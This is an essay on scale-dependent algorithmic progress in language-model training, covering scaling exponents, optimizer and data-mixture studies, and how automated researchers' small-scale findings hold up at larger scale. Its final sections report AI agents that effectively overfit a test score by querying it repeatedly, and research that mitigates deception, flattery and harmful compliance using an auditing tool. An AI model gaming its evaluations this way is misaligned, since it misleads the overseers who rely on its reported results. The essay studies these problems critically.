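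- If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, and the innovation is scale-complementary.
- If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, and the innovation is scale-neutral.
- If α′ is smaller than α, the gain shrinks and eventually turns into a loss, and the innovation is scale-specific.

In an invented example, α is 0.050. The first new method has an α′ of 0.055 and a gain of 0.8 at 10^19 FLOP, so it is worse than the old method there. Its gain grows by a factor of 1.23 with each tenfold increase in compute, so it catches up at about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and reaches a gain of about 2.3 at 10^24. The second new method has an α′ of 0.045 and a gain of 2 at 10^19 FLOP. Its advantage disappears at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and at 10^24 its gain is about 0.56, so it needs almost twice as much compute as the old method. An automated loop that tests both at 10^19 FLOP would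 keep the second method and discard the first.

The formula no longer applies if the methods level off at different losses. A new method with a higher floor can't reach some of the losses that the old one can, so f(C) has no value there. Small experiments often can't identify the floor. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) sets it to zero for this reason and fits a separate power law to each optimizer. At one target loss, the fits give Muon a gain of 1.55 over AdamW, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. That interval doesn't cover the gain at other scales.

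### How a small error in the slope changes the answer

Suppose a lab measures a gain of 1.2 at 10^19 FLOP and estimates that both exponents are 0.050, but its estimate of α′ could be off by 0.005 in either direction. The possible gains at larger scale are:

| True α′ | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.050 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
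| 0.055 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the method could be equivalent to more than tripling the compute or to losing two thirds of it. If the lab estimates the slope from two runs a hundredfold apart in compute, a 2.3% error in the reducible loss of one run is enough to cause this 0.005 error in the exponent. Poor tuning of the small model could easily produce a loss error that large.

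Even so, tests at several scales can reveal a trend that a single test would miss. The first invented method does worse than the old one at 10^19 FLOP, but its gain would rise from 0.53 at 10^17 to 0.65 at 10^18 and 0.80 at 10^19. A researcher who saw all three results would have a good reason to try 10^20. But the runs would have to be precise, because the method's reducible loss would go only from 3.6% above the old method's at 10^17 to 1.2% above it at 10^19.

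### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalization layers from post-norm to pre-norm cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing the older SGD optimizer with AdamW cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding the order of tokens cut it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

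The combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual gains. When the team restored four older components together, multiplying the individual gains predicted a difference of 3.55 times, but the measured difference was 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, which reads tokens one by one and carries a summary forward. The predicted advantage was 21.7 times, and the measured advantage was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run badly partly because the engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage. A forecaster who multiplies the gains in an automated researcher's log could similarly overestimate their combined effect.

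Even with rough allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain at this small scale was about 76 times, far below 22,000. The team then tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted power laws to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upward. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a "retro" Transformer with the four older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at the loss the Transformer reaches with roughly 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times at a lower loss.

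Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between the retro and modern Transformers as scale-neutral because their scaling exponents are so close. But even a difference of 0.004, if real, would multiply the gain by about 1.6 over five orders of magnitude of compute.

The other scale-dependent change was the correction of Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The team calculated this gain without new training runs, by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law holds and working out how much compute the older rule wastes. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP, 1.01 at 10^19, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A single test at 10^19 FLOP would therefore have found almost no benefit. Because the gain shrinks and then grows, an innovation can belong to different classes over different ranges of compute.

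### How much of the historical gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, and got a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to a Transformer that follows Kaplan and colleagues' rule accounts for a factor of 352, and the corrected rule accounts for another factor of 3.7. All other innovations together account for a factor of about 2.6. Because the gains multiply, the team measures each share on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

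The experiments cover only a small part of that range. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The power laws are therefore based on little more than one order of magnitude of compute, and the extrapolation covers almost five more. When the team changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the logarithmic gain, so that finding is much more reliable than the total.

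The LSTM's slope is probably the weakest part. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of model, but on runs with only 5% of the recommended data, and few researchers have studied how LSTMs should scale. The team acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap. The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, which covers only the scatter around the fitted line.

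The size of the gain also depends on which method gets the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. By the team's rounded exponents and coefficients, a retro Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that much compute using about 1/230 as much. But an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The second ratio is close to the team's figure of 1,309 for the two scale-dependent changes. The C in the formula for f(C) is the old method's compute, so a forecaster who enters the new method's compute instead could be wrong by a factor of six.

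Scale-dependent gains can also make progress seem to continue when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

That constant 2 is an estimate from the literature and may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The advantage is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ in size, but if the advantage does grow with compute, the scale-dependent share of past progress would be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

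### What tests at two model sizes can show

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale. It classifies its two most important examples, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, from published results without testing them. It puts the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, based on the translation experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it, and the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7 to 11 times. The 11 comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, two models that differ in many other ways.

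The team did test five smaller innovations on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. Two of them change attention. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention makes the parallel units of an attention layer, called heads, share one set of stored information about earlier tokens. The other three are layer normalization, rotary embeddings (a way of encoding token order) and FlashAttention, which reorganizes the attention calculation to suit the GPU's memory. The compute-equivalent gains were:

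| Innovation | Classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

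The compute-dependent innovations did less harm in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but neither clearly helped. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention is also inconsistent with the reported losses. Its lowest loss in the larger model was 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542, and the team's definition implies a gain of at least 1 for any method that beats the baseline's loss within the same number of steps.

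More surprisingly, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at around 220 million parameters, which is implausible because developers use rotary embeddings and normalization in far larger models. The short training runs may explain part of the fall. The team estimates that full training would take about 600,000 steps, and the two models may have been at different stages after 50,000. Two model sizes are too few to tell a lasting trend from an effect of short training.

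### Can small experiments find innovations that need scale?

Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay about whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion. He argued that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that this is false. Researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention at tiny scale. The final experiments in the original papers took around 10^19 FLOP, about 10 million times less than current frontier runs, and Greenblatt thinks the initial discoveries probably took 5 to 100 times less than that. Later versions of these ideas probably relied on larger experiments, but how much those refinements added is unclear.

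Greenblatt's main point is that small experiments can still find improvements whose gains grow with compute. The experiments need to identify improvements that work at large scale, but those improvements don't have to work equally well at small scale. If a gain grows predictably, a researcher can measure the trend and extrapolate it. In principle, careful work could predict a large gain at the frontier from a slight or even negative one in small experiments.

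Greenblatt also argued that the experiments did not support Josephson's claim. In the version he was discussing, multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent innovation with test results, and the team had measured its effect on training loss. But its purpose is to make a trained model run faster and use less memory. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the 2019 paper that introduced it, the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed barely changed. Greenblatt noted that anyone could predict the benefit for a large model by calculating how much memory it saves.

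Greenblatt accepted that unpublished methods at AI companies may be less predictable. He also noted that the three examples are unrepresentative, because people chose them as unusually large advances, which are easier to spot early and in small experiments. Like the Prontosil story, the examples also leave out ideas that looked equally good in small experiments and then failed.

The researcher Tom Davidson raised a similar challenge, pointing out that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hadn't slowed as frontier-scale runs became rarer. In his essay, Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies are now much larger than they used to be. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to the training of GPT-4, but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this size are probably enough to identify compute-dependent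 innovations without constant frontier runs.

This reply is much weaker than the original claim, because it concedes that companies can find these innovations well below frontier scale. Sanderson and colleagues also say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments. The remaining dispute is over how much smaller those experiments can be.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small runs reveal the value of some innovations but not others. At about a hundredth of the compute used in one of Karpathy's five-minute runs, their Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, so an automated loop could have noticed its advantage immediately. By contrast, the benefit of correcting Kaplan and colleagues' rule was almost undetectable at 10^19 FLOP. A researcher could have predicted the benefit at larger scales only by measuring how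 the best model size changes with compute.

### Why optimizer gains seem to shrink

The best evidence on shrinking gains comes from optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Researchers had claimed twofold gains for several of the alternatives.

Much of the claimed gain came from weak baselines. Several earlier studies had trained AdamW with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, which was too low for a model of 100 million parameters. Correcting it made AdamW almost twice as efficient. Wen and colleagues then tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and found that no alternative had a gain above 1.4.

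The remaining gain also shrank as models grew. For Muon and SOAP, two of the best alternatives to AdamW, it fell from a factor of 1.3 or 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, models trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.0% across ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

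More data had the opposite effect. At a fixed model size, the gains of Muon, SOAP and a similar optimizer called Kron grew as the team trained on more tokens. Muon was the best of the three at up to four times the data that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Total compute is therefore not enough to predict the gain, which may fall if a company spends ten times the compute on a larger model and rise if it spends it on more data.

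It isn't clear whether Muon's gain really shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from formulas fitted to smaller ones. They checked the AdamW formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. But that check can't show that Muon's settings were equally good. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 in larger models only under the right scaling rules. They also varied the larger models' settings by a factor of two in either direction and found nothing better.

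The two studies also differ in the amount of training data and batch size. Qiu and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues' lowest gains came from runs with eight times as many. Qiu and colleagues also used smaller batches, of about 120,000 tokens against at least 400,000. They expect larger batches to favor Muon, so batch size doesn't explain why Wen and colleagues found a smaller gain.

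### When better tuning reverses the trend

A weak baseline can also make a growing gain appear to shrink. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) studied a version of Muon that reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls during training. In a very small model, the new version had a gain of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but 1.03 when Xin tuned both.

Xin repeated the comparison at three sizes, with mixture-of-experts models that use 1.9 million to 15 million parameters for each token. The new version's advantage, in bits per byte, was:

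| Parameters used per token | Same settings | Both versions tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

As models get larger, the new version's advantage over ordinary Muon grows by about 40% when the settings are tuned. When both use the same settings, the advantage shrinks by almost a third, which would suggest a scale-specific innovation. The shared settings had too much weight decay, which hurt ordinary Muon more and inflated the new version's advantage. Those settings were closer to the best values in larger models, so the inflation shrank and hid the growth of the real advantage.

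The growth is still uncertain. Xin used several random seeds only for the smallest model, and some of the best settings for the larger models were outside the range tested. Predicting the largest model's settings from the two smaller ones raised its loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020, a large fraction of the advantage Xin was trying to measure. But the comparison shows that researchers need to tune both methods at every size before they can classify an innovation.

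### Larger measurements from 2026

Few groups can do that much tuning on models with billions of parameters, but some have compared Muon and AdamW at larger scale. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the two on models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters that generate images by removing noise. At all four sizes, Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, and it improved a measure of image quality by 12.9 to 19.1%. However, each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in fewer hours of training. A gain per step may therefore have no value to a company limited mainly by chip time.

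For language models, Muon's advantage over AdamW may depend on batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW becomes unstable and gives diminishing returns as batches grow, while Muon handles large batches better. Its experiments include a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token, trained on a trillion tokens. That took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times more than Wen and colleagues' small runs. Developers usually train larger models with larger batches, which let them spread training over more chips. Muon could therefore become more valuable at the frontier even if its advantage at a fixed batch size stays the same or shrinks.

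Some companies already train their largest models with Muon, including Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. Muon therefore works at that scale, but we don't know how much compute it saves there because nobody has published a matching run with AdamW.

### Gains that reverse

Data filtering may be a clearer example of a scale-specific innovation. Forethought describes a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which removing low-quality text helped when compute was limited but helped less as compute grew. With enough compute, not filtering at all worked best. One possible reason is that a strict filter leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it more often. A five-minute run would never reach that point, so an automated researcher using such runs to choose a filter would tend to pick one that is too strict for long runs.

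An optimizer's advantage can also reverse after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. AdamW overtook Muon once the models had seen enough pretraining data, and larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter to reach that point. The team's explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which does less harm if the correct token's score is far above the others relative to the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. Models pretrained with Muon do better on this measure when pretraining data is limited, and those pretrained with AdamW do better when it is plentiful.

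## When a better small-scale score does not mean a more useful model

Most of the gains described so far are in validation loss, but users care about downstream tasks, such as answering questions, writing code and working through long documents. A loop that selects on loss therefore produces more useful models only if loss tracks performance on those tasks. It often does, as long as the training data stays the same.

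### Equal loss on the same data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one they measured the loss on ordinary web text, L_x, and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, L_y. The two followed a simple curve:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the irreducible errors on the web text and the answers, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Model size and optimizer settings had little or no effect, and even switching from a Transformer to Mamba, a state-space model, barely moved it. Changing the training data moved it a lot. So two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on these benchmarks.

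Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way to express loss) and relied on it when they compared pre-norm with post-norm. They checked it by plotting accuracy on a few easy benchmarks against loss, and both designs followed the same trend. Karpathy's loop meets the main condition because the agent can't change the training data. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a single curve across model sizes and several strategies for stretching limited data.

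But there are exceptions even when the data is fixed. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 subnetworks ("experts") per layer. Adding experts lowered the loss and improved scores on factual questions. On grade-school math problems, scores improved up to a point and then sometimes got worse while the loss kept falling. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts for each token did better on reasoning tasks. An automated researcher that judged models only by loss would keep adding experts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues may have missed this effect because their benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, with little multi-step math.

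### From lower loss to higher scores

Comparing losses helps a researcher choose between two recipes, but a forecaster also needs to know how much a given drop in loss improves performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

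That percentage depends partly on how researchers run the tests. Scores on one commonsense benchmark followed an irregular curve in one set of experiments and a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices. Scores on a reading benchmark showed no trend among models with similar losses, but did show one across a wider range of losses. Edits in an automated loop usually differ very little in loss, so benchmark scores will often fail to distinguish them.

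Many abilities give no signal at all in small models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, relate accuracy to loss with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above b, L0 is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. Suppose each question on a test has four answer choices, so b is 0.25, and let a be 0.65, L0 be 1.0 and k be 10. Cutting the loss from 1.60 to 1.55 raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while cutting it from 1.05 to 1.00 raises accuracy by 8 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error near the guessing level is about 1.4 points, so the first improvement would be too small to detect.

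Tasks with several steps are harder still. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by scoring the probability that a small model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets the answer right. When Magnusson and colleagues did this for two coding benchmarks, small models went from being nearly useless for choosing between datasets to letting researchers choose correctly about 80% of the time. The method didn't help with two math benchmarks.

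### Choosing training data

When models are trained on different datasets, equal loss no longer implies equal ability. Even the choice of validation text can change which dataset looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions in a conversation at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code.

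Researchers therefore often compare datasets by benchmark scores instead. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' results predicted which dataset would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models predicted this correctly for about 80% of pairs. Under the selection model's bell-curve assumptions, that corresponds to a high predictive validity of about 0.81.

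However, training the target models took at most 7 × 10^20 FLOP, around 700,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The 25 datasets also differ considerably, whereas an automated researcher refining a single dataset would choose between much more similar candidates. For the same compute, eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size. A ranking at one size can't predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, and the fitted curves often crossed, though noise may explain some of the crossings.

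Wang and colleagues object that this experiment used the same training settings for every dataset, while a company would tune the large model for the dataset it chose. Dataset rankings from small models trained at ordinary learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from a larger model tuned this way. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at very low learning rates, which raised the correlation above 0.92 for three kinds of small model.

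They explain the improvement by considering a single training update. One part of the resulting change in validation loss is proportional to the learning rate and reflects how relevant the training text is to the validation text. Another part is proportional to the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking. Dividing the learning rate by 30 shrinks the first part by a factor of 30 and the second by a factor of 900.

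A proxy can also be too small. *Olmix* (2026) compared mixtures of data sources and found that rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of 0.896 with those from models with 1 billion. For models with 1 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73.

### Why the best mixture depends on the budget

Developers usually have far less high-quality text than ordinary web text, so a long run has to repeat the good text more often. A run of T tokens that draws a share h of them from a source with n unique tokens goes through that source T × h / n times. If a lab has 117 million tokens of high-quality encyclopedia text and makes it 30% of the mixture, a run of 500 million tokens goes through it about 1.3 times, and a run of 8 billion more than 20 times. A mixture chosen using short runs therefore tends to include more of the good text than a long run can use.

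Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (*Repetition Mismatch*, 2026) measured the resulting error by training the same models for different lengths of time. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in the shortest run differed from the best share in the full run by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they shrank the high-quality dataset in proportion to the run, so that the model trained on it as many times as in the full run, the error fell to 0.10.

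This fix is not always the best choice. It made the error worse for a model with 30 million parameters. For the largest model, fitting a line without the fix to the best mixtures from two short training lengths gave an error of 0.09, but used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%.

Repetition also limits how strictly a lab should filter its data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the top 5% of documents by quality gave the best results up to about 5 billion training tokens. After that, the top 10% did better.

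The best number of passes over the training data can also depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that 36 passes over a Wikipedia dataset worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 passes were clearly better at 80 million.

### An architecture that passed the usual tests

The Chinese company MiniMax has reported that small-scale benchmarks misled it about an architecture. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. In its Text-01 model, MiniMax used Lightning Attention, which needs less computation, in most layers and kept full attention in the rest. Haohai Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax published in October 2025, that small hybrid models did as well as full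 attention on the standard benchmarks, but larger ones had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax later went back to full attention for its M2 model.

The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), confirms this account. Neither source gives scores for the small and large hybrids, so we can't tell whether the weakness grew with scale or was already there in small models but didn't show up on the benchmarks.

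A separate experiment shows how easily benchmarks can miss such a weakness. MiniMax tried a hybrid with sliding-window attention, in which some layers look back only a limited distance, at the scale of M2, which has 230 billion parameters:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
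| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Longer and harder tests exposed the difference, not a larger model, since both models were the same size. A very small model might have scored too badly on those tests to reveal the difference. The result also suggests a limit to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly matters, since their benchmarks consist of short questions.

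MiniMax developed new proxy metrics for multi-hop reasoning and improved the Lightning hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun doubted that those metrics would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, and the company had not run the experiments to find out.

The failure didn't rule out other ways of reducing the compute used by attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which each token attends to at most 16 blocks of 128 earlier tokens. In a model with 109 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, this design performed about as well as full attention.

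### Inference cost

Once a model is in use, its running cost can matter more than a small difference in loss, as with multi-query attention. For texts of one million tokens, the new MiniMax design cuts attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4, but in practice it speeds up reading the prompt by a factor of 14.2 and generating text by a factor of 7.6.

A short training run can miss this benefit entirely. On texts of up to 2,048 tokens, 16 blocks cover the whole text, so the design selects the same tokens as full attention. Loss on such texts wouldn't show the design's savings or how much worse it might perform on longer texts.

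A test that takes little compute is to time the model on the intended chips, with realistic text lengths and numbers of users. Speed depends mostly on the model's shape, so a lab can often time a full-size model before training it. The test should include the software that serves users. Sun notes that linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision and still needed good support for reusing stored results from earlier parts of a conversation.

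### Stability in long runs

A method can lower the loss in a short run and still make a long run more likely to fail. Suppose it causes a serious failure once every 100,000 steps on average. A 5,000-step test would have only about a 5% chance of revealing the problem, but a million-step run would almost certainly fail at least once.

A lab can look for warning signs by comparing how far each method lets it raise a small model's learning rate before training breaks down. Another warning sign is that a method is hard to tune, as post-norm is. Running the same short test at high and low numerical precision can reveal rounding problems. MiniMax discovered serious precision problems with Lightning Attention only during reinforcement learning, and Sun thinks it could have found them earlier. None of these tests can rule out a failure that occurs only in large models or late in training.

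### Behavior after further training

Pretraining loss also doesn't show how well a model will learn from post-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. For one model with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning. When they trained a model of that size on seven times as much data, 0.1 gave the lowest loss and 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned results. Only their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had the same best value for both, which was 1.0.

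A lab can test for this by briefly fine-tuning both candidates on example answers to the same few tasks and comparing them again. A short run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a reward, would be a more direct test. However, the tasks must be easy enough for the small model to solve some of them, because a model that always fails gets no useful reward signal.

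Sometimes a test before reinforcement learning is enough to reveal a problem that the loss doesn't show. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, models with too many experts were worse at reasoning, and reinforcement learning did not remove this disadvantage. A math test right after pretraining would therefore have revealed it.

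## What happened when automated researchers' small-scale findings were scaled up

In 2026, several teams tried changes at larger scale that automated researchers had found in small experiments. This kind of trial simultaneously tests several of the steps in going from a score to a forecast. Some changes kept working, others stopped helping, and a few became harmful.

### From small open models to Claude Sonnet 4

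Anthropic has tested one such finding on a commercial model. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) reported experiments with two open Qwen models, a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

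The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a test score. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% using only the weak model's labels, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

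Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they had guided their search with the same test that produced the 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test was in effect a validation set.

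The team therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks that involved checking math answers and computer code. They retuned the hyperparameters but did not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

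The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78. If the full report is right, nobody has published a test of the 0.97 method on a production model.

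Before training, this method prompts the student to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, and combines the student's preference with the teacher's label to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the process repeats. The method failed on the production data because Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly, since they asked for a one-letter answer without letting the model reason first.

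Anthropic cautions that its scoring method was simple and that it evaluated only one idea. The model, the data and the training system changed together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. The trial is a good example of how a method can depend on something that happens to be true of the small model, but it provides very little evidence of how often that happens.

Testing on small models probably also made some good ideas look bad. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. These approaches might have worked on larger models.

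### Safety fixes on models up to 4.7 times larger

A second Anthropic project, published in August 2026, had better results with a smaller jump in scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of unwanted behavior to reduce, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

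Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which rewards balanced progress. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives 40%, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

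Each behavior also had a benchmark withheld from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on it in all ten cases. For each behavior, the team then took the leading methods, picked the one with the best withheld score, and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement held for all ten behaviors. It also held for almost all of them under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. Petri was a cleaner test than the withheld benchmark because the team hadn't used it to choose the methods.

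This is strong evidence that the methods help on somewhat larger models. But at the larger size, they were compared with the untreated model, which is a weak baseline. A forecaster would also want to know whether the method that did best on the small model still outperformed the others on the larger one.

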